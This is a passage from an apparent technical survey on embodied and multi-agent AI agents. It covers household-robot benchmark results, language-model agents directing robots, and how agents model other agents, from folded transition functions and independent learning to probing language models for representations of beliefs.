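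Diagnosing why a robot is stuck doesn't help if its policy can't make the necessary movement. Larchenko and colleagues had one language model watch their learned policy and another take over briefly when the robot was stuck. They could not attribute any gain to these interventions. The system scored zero on all eight attempts at attaching a camera to a tripod or making cabinet doors. After each recovery, control returned to a policy that couldn't do the precise step.

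### The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) is a contest based on the household benchmark that supplied the coffee-mug goal. It has 100 simulated tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and provides 200 human demonstrations of each. The robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms, and sees through one camera on its head and one on each wrist. It must finish each task within 1.5 times the average duration of the human demonstrations.

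An episode's score is the share of goal conditions the robot meets. With the three conditions for the coffee mugs, a robot that empties the full mug but puts only one mug in the dishwasher would score 0.67.

| System | Test | Average score | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The North Star, 1st | Hidden | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| He and colleagues, 2nd | Hidden | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 9th | Public | 0.446 | 27.3% |
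| 2025 winner, on 50 tasks | Hidden | 0.260 | 12.4% |

The leaderboard lists the winner's method only as "Hierarchical Phys. RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, but the entry gives no details of what the system improved or how. A Huawei team with the same name came fourth in the previous year's contest with a score of 0.120, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025).

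He et al. came second without a language-model agent directing the robot. They trained their world action model on all 20,000 demonstrations, then added small sets of extra weights for groups of tasks and for skills such as picking up and opening. The task-group weights alone raised the score on the public test from 0.434 to 0.494.

#### One policy and a language-model agent

Larchenko and colleagues, who won the 2025 contest, used a single VLA for all 100 tasks and scored 0.392 on the public test. On the 50 tasks that were also in the 2025 contest, the score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, despite a shorter time limit. The policy receives a learned code for one of the 100 tasks instead of an instruction, so it can't take on a task outside the list.

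For 14 tasks, an agent that uses GPT-6 Astra replaced the policy. The agent has tools to look through the cameras, measure where an object is and set a goal for a movement, such as a gripper position. A conventional controller then works out the joint movements. Improving these tools mattered more than rewording the prompts. For example, early versions estimated positions from the image alone and missed objects by centimetres, so later versions used measurements from the depth camera.

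Before the test, the agent practised each task in other versions of the scene. It saved the scene before a difficult part, tried that part and checked which goal conditions were met. After repeated failures, it compared its movements with human demonstrations, restored the scene and tried again. It then wrote down a procedure that worked. Larchenko and colleagues froze the agent's conversation and notes before the test, and during the test it could no longer save scenes or check the goal conditions.

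On the 14 tasks, the agent averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. On installing smoke detectors, the agent scored 1.0 and the policy 0.10. But the team chose these tasks because the policy did poorly on them and either the agent had done better in trials or the policy's score was so close to zero that the agent could hardly do worse, so the results don't show that the agent is six times as good at household tasks in general.

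The submission scored 0.446 partly because the team ran out of time and included only 106 of the agent's 140 episodes. If the agent had replaced the policy in all of them, the expected score would have been about

0.392 + (14/100) × (0.639 − 0.108) ≈ 0.466

A different GPT-6 Astra agent, which He and colleagues describe, attempted one version of each of the 100 tasks and fully solved 37%. This result better indicates how such an agent performs on tasks nobody has picked, although its developers ran the test themselves. Other benchmarks also show large differences between types of task. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), the three strongest agents succeeded in 38% of attempts at moving objects and 11% of attempts at using tools.

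The agents are also expensive. Larchenko and colleagues' agent took a median of 38 minutes per episode and cost tens of dollars in fees. Fully testing their learned policy over 1,000 episodes cost about $300, or 30 cents per episode.

#### Partial credit and reliability

An agent can score highly on a task that it rarely completes. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that scored 0.84 on storing food but fully completed the task in one of ten attempts. The system completed every attempt at cooking hot dogs and none at making pizza.

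That system scored 0.641 on the public test but 0.498 on the hidden one, where a memory limit forced its developers to use a much smaller language model as the planner. Their action model without a planner also fell, from 0.604 to 0.495, so the smaller planner probably isn't the main reason for the drop. On the public test, the developers had chosen the best model and settings for each task, which may have inflated the score.

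He and colleagues' robot scored almost the same on both tests, but it was inconsistent. It could evidently do most of these tasks some of the time. When they took the best result for each version of each task from all their past evaluations, 79.5% were full successes, but their final system had only about half as many.

### Physical robots

Success in simulation doesn't show that a robot could do the same tasks in someone's home. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a physical Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a kitchen it had never seen. A GPT Astra model directs the robot by calling ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, without a vision-language-action (VLA) model in between. The robot stores images of places it has visited so it can return to objects that are out of view.

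In one demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. In another, with no training data from that kitchen, it fetched a person's medicine, which it couldn't see at the start. Demonstrations like these show that a robot can work in an unfamiliar room, but not how often it would succeed.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* tested physical robots on 12 tabletop tasks in settings such as a study, a bedroom and a kitchen. A new vision-language-action model succeeded in 139 of 240 trials, or 57.9%, compared with 26.7% for π0.5. It pushed a keyboard back into place in 17 of 20 trials but unpacked a parcel in only 5 of 20. Each task had its own policy, trained on 200 demonstrations, so these figures don't measure performance in unfamiliar homes.

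The same work includes a longer task, making filter coffee, which takes the robot about four minutes. The robot sometimes missed its grasp on the filter. When the VLA tried again, it completed the step in 14 of 100 trials at one point in the task and 8 of 100 at another. The researchers then added a small network that uses the history of the failed attempt, and success rose to 94 and 82 out of 100. The arm could make the movement, but the original policy tended not to recover from a missed grasp.

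### A long software task

Language agents can complete much longer tasks when they work on software. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

Translating a program into Rust suits an agent because the old program already defines what the new one should do. The Rust compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code, and automated tests can check whether the program behaves as its developers expect. When a test fails, the agent can read the error, change the code and run the test again.

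A coding agent can also undo mistakes more easily than a kitchen robot that spills coffee, because it can usually restore an earlier version of a file. However, tests cover only what someone thought to check, and a program that passes them may still be slow or hard for people to maintain.

### What these settings share

In all this work, the agent mostly acts alone. A machine can usually check whether the agent has reached its goal, and little changes unless the agent changes it. Some of these conditions matter more than others.

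Checkable goals help some agents more than others. The policy from He and colleagues learned by imitating people and wasn't told during the test whether it had met the goal conditions, so the conditions were mainly used to score it. The GPT-6 Astra agent relied on goal conditions to learn during practice. Once it lost access to them, it sometimes got stuck in a loop because an unfinished task looked finished. A coding agent can often keep running its tests until they pass. None of these experiments measured how much worse an agent would do if it practised without such feedback.

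The agents also benefit from tasks in which nothing important changes while they think, unlike cooking, where food in a hot pan would keep cooking during the delay. Larchenko and colleagues paused the simulation while the Astra agent was thinking, and its episodes took about 17 times as long as the simulated events. RoboThink's robot stands still for about eight seconds each time it consults the reasoning agent.

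Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that unexpected changes are a serious problem. They tested RoboThink with random faults in scenes that looked different from those in training, and it succeeded 58% of the time. In another set of tests, where something in the scene changed during the episode, it succeeded only 20% of the time. The policy alone succeeded 22% and 4% of the time, respectively. The two sets contain different tasks, so not all of the difference between their results is due to the change.

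Even in a static environment, a policy can depend heavily on familiar details. Larchenko and colleagues' policy scored 0.757 on cooking bacon in 2025 but zero in 2026. In seven of the ten test scenes, the bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in the training demonstrations. The lower shelf is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the policy also failed in the other three scenes. But much of the success in this section comes from agents that had demonstrations of the same task, had practised it or, in Bun's case, had a finished program to copy.

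It is hardest to tell how much these results depend on the agent working alone, because none of the tests included a second person or robot working alongside it. Tasks shared with a partner, covered in a later section, test this directly. Training data can also leave out other people. Wu and colleagues removed first-person videos in which someone else's hands were prominent, because such videos can obscure the link between what the camera wearer sees and how the wearer's hands move. This makes it easier for the network to learn how to use hands, but gives it fewer examples of what to do when another person reaches for the same cup.

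## Treating other agents as part of the environment

The agents in the last section mostly worked alone. Suppose the cup robot now shares its kitchen with a housemate who sometimes puts cups away. Folding her into the environment turns her actions into chance events in the robot's world model.

### The folded transition function

When two agents act in the same turn, the next state depends on both of their actions. Let T(s, a, u, s′) be the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the robot takes action a and the housemate takes action u. The robot can't plan with this joint function alone, because it doesn't choose u. But if π(u | s) is the probability that she takes action u in state s, the robot can average over everything she might do:

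T̄(s, a, s′) = Σᵤ π(u | s) × T(s, a, u, s′)

It can average the rewards in the same way:

R̄(s, a) = Σᵤ π(u | s) × R(s, a, u)

*MAT-Agent* (2025) gives a version for several other agents, in which π is the product of their individual action probabilities. T̄ and R̄ have the same form as T and R in an ordinary POMDP, so the robot can use any single-agent planning method.

Suppose the cup is on the counter and the robot spends the next ten minutes in another room. The housemate has a 30% chance of clearing the cup away. When she does, she puts it in the cupboard 90% of the time and in the dishwasher 10% of the time (these numbers are invented). The folded function gives the cup a 70% chance of staying on the counter, a 27% chance of being in the cupboard and a 3% chance of being in the dishwasher. The robot's world model now includes these probabilities but doesn't record who moves the cup.

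A designer can set the values of π in several ways. In *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013), a level-0 agent assumes that the other agent is equally likely to take any of its actions. A designer could instead count how often the housemate takes each action, or calculate the probabilities from a theory of why she acts as she does. With any of these methods, the robot receives only the resulting probabilities.

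### When folding in is exact

Averaging loses nothing under three conditions, each of which can fail: the other agent's policy stays fixed, depends only on the state the robot models, and does not respond to the robot's own policy. When all three hold, T̄ gives the true probability of each next state, so the best plan under T̄ is the best plan for living with that housemate. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) concludes that single-agent learning algorithms are sufficient when the other agents aren't learning.

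Suppose the housemate's policy changes when she starts a new job, and she now clears the cup away in only 5% of ten-minute periods. The robot still assumes 30%, so when it comes back after an hour, it calculates a 12% chance (0.7⁶) that the cup is still on the counter, when the correct figure is 74% (0.95⁶). It will probably search the cupboard first.

The other agent's policy might also depend on something the robot doesn't model. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while if only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In repeated play, the tit-for-tat strategy is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the opponent's previous move.

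Now suppose an agent's state doesn't include previous moves. It knows only that its opponent has cooperated in 90% of rounds so far. Cooperating appears to be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points and defecting 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, so the agent defects. Tit-for-tat defects in return from the next round on, and the agent earns 1 point per round instead of 3. If the agent adds its own last move to the state, the folded function is exact again. Cooperating then leads to a state in which the opponent will cooperate, so a planner that looks far enough ahead will cooperate until the last round, without attributing any goal or belief to its opponent.

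Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, give a general version of this repair by putting the other agent's entire history of actions and observations into the hidden state. A single-agent POMDP can then exactly represent any policy that depends on this history, including a learning algorithm. However, the agent has to know the other's policy, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly. In the two-player tiger game below, each player has three actions and six possible observations, which makes 18 combinations per turn and about 1.9 million possible histories after five turns.

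Oliehoek and colleagues compare this to carrying a table with someone while reasoning about how their brain works and everything they see. They look instead for a smaller summary that keeps only the other agent's influence on the problem. For instance, a waiter may need to know how long the cook will take, but not how the cook prepares the food. If the agent doesn't know which policy the other follows, it can treat that policy as a hidden part of the state, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) does.

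A policy that responds to the agent's own is harder to deal with. Suppose the robot's app shows the housemate which chores it will do. So far, the robot has washed dirty cups on weekdays and left them at weekends, when she has washed 80% of them. The robot loses 1 point for washing a cup and 3 points for a cup that is still dirty in the morning. On these figures, it would lose an average of only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points for each cup it leaves, so it stops washing cups altogether. The housemate sees the change in the app, thinks it's unfair and washes only 30% of the cups. The robot now loses an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points per cup.

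The robot mistakenly used the same folded function to compare the old and new settings. Even if one function was exact under the old setting, it would have taken a different one to be exact under the new setting. Remembering more of the past would not have helped, because she changed her behaviour as soon as she saw the new setting.

### The tiger game with two players

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extend the tiger game to two players, who face the same pair of doors and act at the same time. If either opens a door, the tiger's position resets at random. The second player's actions don't directly affect the first player's score, but if the second player opens a door, the growls the first player heard earlier no longer help locate the tiger.

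Suppose the other player opens each door with a probability of 0.1 per turn and listens otherwise. There is then a 20% chance per turn that the tiger's position is reset. The first player hears a growl from the left and believes with a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is there. It listens again, and the prediction step now lowers this probability:

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78

A second growl from the left raises it to

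(0.85 × 0.78) / (0.85 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.22) ≈ 0.953

compared with 0.97 for a player who is alone. With one action left, the threshold for opening the right-hand door is still 0.9, so the player opens it.

The game also includes sounds from the doors. When the other player opens a door, the first player hears a creak from that door 90% of the time, a creak from the wrong door 5% of the time and silence 5% of the time. When the other player listens, there is silence 90% of the time and a false creak from each side 5% of the time. Suppose a creak from the right comes with the second growl. The probability that the other player has opened a door is

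(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.70

A player who uses this figure instead of 20% reaches a very different belief, as the table shows. In every row, the player has heard two growls from the left.

| What the player takes into account | Chance that the other opened a door | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
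| Fixed odds only | 20% | 0.953 | 4.8 |
| Silence with the second growl | 1% | 0.969 | 6.6 |
| A creak with the second growl | 70% | 0.896 | −1.4 |

After a creak, the player should listen, which loses 1 point, instead of opening the door. If the game is about to end, listening is only 0.4 points better. The difference is larger with another turn to come. Listening now and then choosing the best action is worth about 2.9 points, compared with −2.4 for opening the door now and listening afterwards.

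This gain requires no model of a mind. The player infers only that a door has probably opened, and would make the same calculation if a draught sometimes opened the doors.

A player that treats the other player as part of the environment can also hear the creak, but may be unable to use it. If it averages the observation function separately from the transition function, it loses the connection between the sound and the reset. A creak from the right then has a probability of 13.5% wherever the tiger is, so hearing one doesn't change the player's belief. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that treating the other player this way can require a single function that gives the probability of the next state and the observation together. In the tiger game, such a function restores the correct figure of 0.896. It still treats the other player as part of the environment, because it averages over what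 that player might have done.

### What the player loses

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi identify two drawbacks of including the other agent's behavior in the transition function. The best plans become less valuable because information goes out of date, and the agent can't learn how the other behaves because the transition probabilities never change.

Opening the door after two matching growls is worth 6.7 points to a player who is alone and 4.8 to one who allows for the resets. Much of this loss comes from the other player's presence, since the tiger really does move. To isolate the loss from treating the other player as part of the environment, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared a player that does this with one that models the other's beliefs and plans. The two did equally well with one action left. With two or three left, the player that modelled the other did better, but still worse than a player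 who was alone.

The probability of 0.1 for each door came from a model of the other player. With one action left, a rational player opens a door only if its belief is above 0.9 or below 0.1. If all beliefs from 0 to 1 are equally likely, each case has a 10% chance. The folded player uses these probabilities on every turn, although the other player would behave differently earlier in the game, when listening is more useful. The player with a model can account for this difference, and at one point in a three-turn game it calculates only a 3.4% chance that the other will open a door. As a result, its belief after the first growl falls from 0.85 to 0.84, while the folded player's falls to 0.78.

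A player who models the other's beliefs can also predict more from a creak than one who tracks only the creak. The creak suggests that the other player has just opened a door and no longer knows where the tiger is. That player will therefore probably listen for the next two turns, so the first player can rely on two matching growls.

The inability to learn matters more in a long game. Suppose the other player never opens a door. After 40 turns, the folded player still expects a reset 20% of the time. Keeping a tally of the other player's actions would correct this. If the player starts with the original odds, counts them as ten turns of experience and correctly observes 40 turns of listening, its estimate falls to 2/50, or 4%. Game theorists call this *fictitious play*. A player who keeps a tally is still level-0, so the problem comes from the fixed odds and not from failing to model another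 mind. However, the tally assumes that the other player's habits are stable, and would adjust slowly if they changed.

### Agents that learn at the same time

Other agents' habits are least stable when those agents are learning too. Suppose two delivery robots block each other because both drive on the north side of a corridor. Each learns that the other keeps to the north side, so both move to the south side and block each other there. The same thing can then happen again. Each robot's world model was correct for the experience it learned from but out of date by the time the robot used it.

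Researchers call this *non-stationarity*, or the moving-target problem. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, define it by what happens to an agent that doesn't change. If J is the first agent's expected reward, π₁ its policy and π₂ the other agent's, then

J(π₁, π₂ before an update) ≠ J(π₁, π₂ after an update)

Proofs that a single-agent learning algorithm will find a good policy usually assume that the environment behaves the same way throughout. That assumption fails when several agents are learning at once, so the proofs no longer guarantee a good policy.

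Treating other agents as part of the environment can also cause a team to miss its best option. Suppose two robots could lift a table together. They share a reward of 10 if both lift, −10 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Early in training, each chooses at random among four actions, so its partner lifts 25% of the time. Lifting is then worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 on average, while any other action is worth 0.25 × −10 = −2.5. Both robots learn not to lift, which makes lifting look even worse. This problem is called *relative overgeneralisation*. Each robot correctly estimates the value of lifting with a partner that acts at random, but its partner acts that way only early in training.

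Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the ways of coping with non-stationarity into five groups. An agent can ignore the problem, give more weight to recent experience, prepare responses to particular kinds of opponent, learn models of its opponents as it goes, or use theory of mind. Only theory of mind is necessarily unavailable to a level-0 agent, because a model of an opponent can describe only its actions. Faster adaptation isn't always better. If both corridor robots discard old experience more quickly, they may just change sides together more often.

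### Independent learning in StarCraft

Agents that ignore each other's learning have done well as a team on a standard test, although the theory suggests they should do badly. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained teams of units to fight the computer opponent built into the video game StarCraft II. Each unit had to act only on its own observations.

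They used *independent learning*, in which every agent treats the others as part of its environment. Their algorithm, IPPO, applies an ordinary single-agent method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to each unit. They compared it with methods that use *centralised training*, where the learning algorithm has access to information about the whole team even though the units later act separately. One of these, MAPPO, also builds on PPO but judges each situation from the full state of the game. The table shows median win rates after 10 million steps, with MAPPO's figures coming from its developers:

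| Map | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% |
| 3m | 100% | 100% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100% | 100% |

IPPO also beat QMIX, a leading method that learns a value for the team's combined actions, on the first three maps, the difficult ones. It also beat QMIX on some easy maps and was competitive on a few others.

A feature of PPO called *clipping* seems to have been essential. After each batch of games, PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one. In these experiments, clipping meant that the algorithm gained nothing by raising the probability of a successful action by more than 20% in one update, for example from 0.5 to above 0.6. IPPO without clipping did poorly on all six maps tested. Slower learning doesn't fully explain the benefit, because Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tried a lower learning rate without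 clipping and did not get the same improvement. They suggest that clipping prevents occasional updates that would ruin a policy.

The experiment doesn't show that non-stationarity is harmless. The units shared the weights of their neural networks, so they didn't learn entirely separately. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found that IPPO is, in principle, prone to relative overgeneralisation. They suggest that StarCraft avoids the problem because units can coordinate in a series of easy steps, whereas the table-lifting robots must both make the right choice at once.

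*SMACv2* (2022) trained policies on the same StarCraft benchmark but let them see only which unit they controlled and how much time had passed. These policies did worse overall than policies with normal observations, but they did equally well on the easy maps and won some battles on harder ones. When a team can win by following a timed script, its members have little need to respond to each other, so parts of the benchmark were a weak test of whether independent learners can respond to their teammates.

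Results in other games are mixed. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, tested independent learners in four games. In Pong, the best method models its opponent, but a simple independent learner came close to it and beat the rest. A Pong player can do well by following the ball, whatever the opponent is planning. In a cooperative game where each agent knew only the other's destination, most independent learners did worse than the multi-agent methods, but one with a memory matched them. In a game where three slow predators have to trap a faster prey, the independent learners played well individually but did not learn to cooperate.

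*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a larger comparison, also found that the result depends on the task. It tested 16 algorithms in games that mix cooperation and competition. Independent learning consistently matched or beat centralised training where the game rewarded lasting reciprocity, while centralised training did better where agents had to coordinate or prevent free-riding. The proposed explanation is that centralised training disrupts patterns of reciprocity that independent learners discover gradually from their own rewards. However, one of the seven algorithms classed as independent, LOLA, does not simply treat other agents as part of the environment, since it explicitly takes into account how its opponents learn.

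Centralised training can also fail because there is too much to learn. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026), two simulated predators chased two prey on grids of 5×5 and 8×8 squares. In each state, an independent learner estimates the values of its own five actions, while a centralised learner estimates the values of all 25 pairs of actions. After 200,000 episodes, the centralised method was worse for both predators and prey on both grid sizes. Its predators coordinated no better than the independent ones.

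The independent predators did not become a good team either. On the smaller grid, they often caught prey together, but they tended to approach from the same side instead of surrounding it, as one would expect if each simply chased the nearest prey.

Representing joint actions clearly helped in one case. In the main experiments, each centralised predator chose its own action by averaging over what its partner might do. When both instead took the joint action they rated best, as in the textbook version of the method, they caught faster prey in 23.7 steps rather than 40.8. This happened only on the smaller grid and with unlimited stamina. On the larger grid, in at least 80% of cases, the predators had never tried the joint action they rated best, so its rating was unreliable. One predator could also catch prey alone in every version of the game, so these experiments don't show how independent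 learners would do when teamwork is essential.

IPPO is still used as a baseline. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) applies it to teams of agents that differ from one another and describes the other agents as part of the "non-stationary transition dynamics". The StarCraft result is good evidence that a team can learn to win this way. But those units fought beside the teammates they had trained with, and by the end of training, a teammate's behaviour may be stable enough to treat as part of the environment.

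### Agents that others predict

Treating other agents as part of the environment also leaves out the fact that they may be predicting the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a basic flaw in how researchers usually describe learning agents. The standard theory describes what they call a *decoupled* agent, whose policy is treated as separate from the world, so that the agent can consider changing its policy while everything else stays the same.

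The argument is that other agents may be predicting this one, and what they do depends on what they expect it to do. To predict them accurately, it must consider how they predict it, so it has to represent itself as part of the world. An *embedded* agent does this by forming beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. It predicts its own future actions as well as its observations.

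Once the other agents' policies are given, a decoupled agent faces what Meulemans and colleagues call a *personal environment*. This generalizes the folded world because it can depend on the full history and include how the other agents learn. The agent can consider many possible personal environments and update their probabilities with experience. If it initially gives the true one a probability above zero, its predictions will eventually become accurate even if the others keep learning, so non-stationarity alone does not rule out this kind of folding.

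An agent can't easily make sure that the true environment is among the possibilities it considers. Suppose Agent A lists the policies that Agent B might follow, and B does the same for A. Each then chooses its best policy. If B's choice isn't on A's list, A can add it, but this may change A's best policy to one that isn't on B's list. B then has to expand its list, which may change its best policy again. Meulemans and colleagues credit earlier mathematical work with finding a set of possibilities that avoids this circularity for decoupled agents, so the circularity alone doesn't prove that an agent has to be embedded.

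The two kinds of agent differ more clearly when they meet agents like themselves. Suppose two copies of the same program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. A decoupled agent assumes that its twin will cooperate with some fixed probability p. Its expected payoff is 3p if it cooperates and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p if it defects. Defecting is better for any p, so both copies defect and earn 1 point each.

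An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's. If the two make the same choice with probability q, the expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, for defecting. Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Exact copies always make the same choice (q = 1), so they both cooperate and earn 3 points each. In the notation of the folded function, the agent has replaced π(u | s) with P(u | s, a), which also depends on its own action.

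Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating with a twin is rational. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its action would bring about. Its choice doesn't cause its twin's, and defecting earns more whatever the twin does. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept that the twins will probably act alike and still recommend defecting. Under *evidential decision theory*, which Meulemans and colleagues favour, an agent chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. The case for cooperating therefore depends on a disputed theory of choice as well as on accurate prediction.

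Other cases don't depend on this dispute. Suppose pedestrians often step in front of a delivery robot because they know it always stops for them. The designer considers a new rule under which the robot slows down but keeps moving if there is room. A simulation in which pedestrians behave as before would predict many near misses, but real pedestrians would learn about the new rule and might wait. The robot's policy affects what people expect and therefore what they do, so the designer should take their reaction into account even under causal decision theory.

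The designer could deal with this without an embedded agent, for example by testing the new rule on a few streets and estimating a new folded function from the results. This works if trials are inexpensive and people settle into new habits quickly. An agent that represented itself as something pedestrians predict could anticipate their reaction before the trial.

Meulemans and colleagues support their argument with proofs about idealised agents, whose beliefs cover every universe that a computer program could generate. No real agent could fully carry out the calculations this requires, but Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance to agents built on large pretrained models, which can also predict both actions and observations. For example, a language model trained on records of web browsing can predict the next click and the page that follows it.

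## Whether an agent can represent other minds without a component for them

Suppose the housemate leaves a cup on the counter and goes out. While she is away, the robot moves the cup to the cupboard. When she comes back for it, she will look on the counter first, because she doesn't know the robot moved it. A robot that tracked only the cup would expect her to open the cupboard. Psychologists call stories like this *false-belief tests* and use them to study theory of mind in people.

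A robot that predicts correctly where she will look may or may not have a part for representing her mind. It helps to keep three things separate:

- **A designed component.** A programmer has given the robot a variable for where she thinks the cup is. Anyone can find it by reading the code.
- **Information in a trained network.** Nobody wrote such a variable, but the network's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing an input) differ depending on what she believes. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*, a simple classifier that they train to read a fact from the activations.
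- **Behaviour that depends on the information.** The robot acts differently because of what she believes, for example by telling her that the cup is in the cupboard. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

A network can contain information it never uses, so finding information with a probe doesn't show that the network's behaviour depends on it. A robot with no component designed to model other minds isn't necessarily level-0.

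### Andreas's argument

Andreas gave an early argument that language models learn something about minds simply by predicting text. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U:

(B, D) → I → U

The training data contain only U. But what a writer says next depends on B and D, so a model that infers them from the text so far will make better predictions. For instance, to continue a passage by someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient, it helps to predict what else such a person would believe.

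Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of other agents mentioned in it, and that these representations affect what the model writes.

Andreas illustrates both claims with an invented encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, another third believe a set B, and the rest believe both. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote them. A probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. This is the best possible accuracy if each token is one proposition, and A and B are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes both sets will draw the first five propositions from only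 one of them 1/16 of the time, and even a perfect reader will then guess wrong, which gives a maximum accuracy of (1 + 1 + 15/16) / 3 ≈ 98%.

Andreas also set the network's starting state to its average state for articles by A authors. The network then produced text consistent with an A author 89% of the time, although he had not trained it to respond to this setting.

For evidence from more realistic models, he turned to earlier experiments by other researchers:

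| What the text reflects | Reading it from the model | Changing it |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's attitude to a product | One unit in a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy | Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews |
| The state of objects, such as whether a beaker is empty | Probes were up to 97% accurate | After researchers edited a beaker to be empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out |
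| An author's aim of telling the truth | No probe | A prompt attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised truthful answers from 38% to 58%, while a prompt with conspiracy theories lowered them to under 20% |

This evidence mostly concerns authors, and the housemate isn't writing the text that the robot's language model reads. Her belief about the cup also differs from the facts, and the beaker experiment can't separate what a character believes from what is true, because the two were the same. Andreas acknowledges that the experiments show only limited aspects of beliefs and desires, not general-purpose representations.

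### Tests with false beliefs

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on short stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. The first character is present for the move in some versions and absent in others. The study compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two locations as the next word.

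Only 14 of the models (34%) made reliably different predictions depending on what the character knew. The best model was correct 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Models ten times larger scored about eight percentage points higher. The main test included no models close in size to today's leading ones, so it gives little evidence of what those can do.

Correct answers can also come from shortcuts, such as repeating the last location in the story. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses stories that rule out the simplest shortcuts. Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna paint it. The order of events varies at random, and both colours always appear, so a model can't succeed by repeating the latest colour or the only one. Three models with about 3 billion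 parameters failed this test and three with about 7 billion passed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

Steele and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. They told a model that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, and asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. They found two separate parts:

- A *value slot* holds a colour. When they copied its contents from a story with another colour, the answer changed to that colour. This worked almost equally well for questions about Anna's belief and about reality, so the slot doesn't mark a colour as believed or true.
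- A *router*, active where the question is asked, selects which colour the model reports. Copying the router's activity from a story about a different object could switch the answer from the true colour to the one Anna believed in. It never brought in the other story's colour.

When the researchers removed the router's activity from one model, OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero. The model had evidently been using the router, so this is stronger evidence than a probe alone.

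Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how a larger model, Llama-3-70B, finds the right answer. In one story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the correct answer to a question about a character's belief is coffee. In a second story with other drinks, the correct answer is tea, which is mentioned first. The researchers copied the model's activations at the last token from the second story into the first. Copying them in the final layers changed the answer to tea, while copying them in earlier layers, between 34 and 52, changed it to beer.

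Beer is the first drink in the original story but isn't the right answer to either question, so the model must at that stage hold something like "the first drink mentioned" and look up the word later. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. If the story states that one character can see another, a further lookback retrieves what the observed character did and updates the observer's beliefs.

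Similar representations appear in other models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which probes on two small models could separately read a character's belief and the actual state of the world. Changing the activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including some the probes had not been trained on. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that adjusting selected parts of models that take both images and text made the models more sensitive to differences in perspective. This matters for robots, which have to work out from camera images what a person has seen.

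#### From a belief to an action

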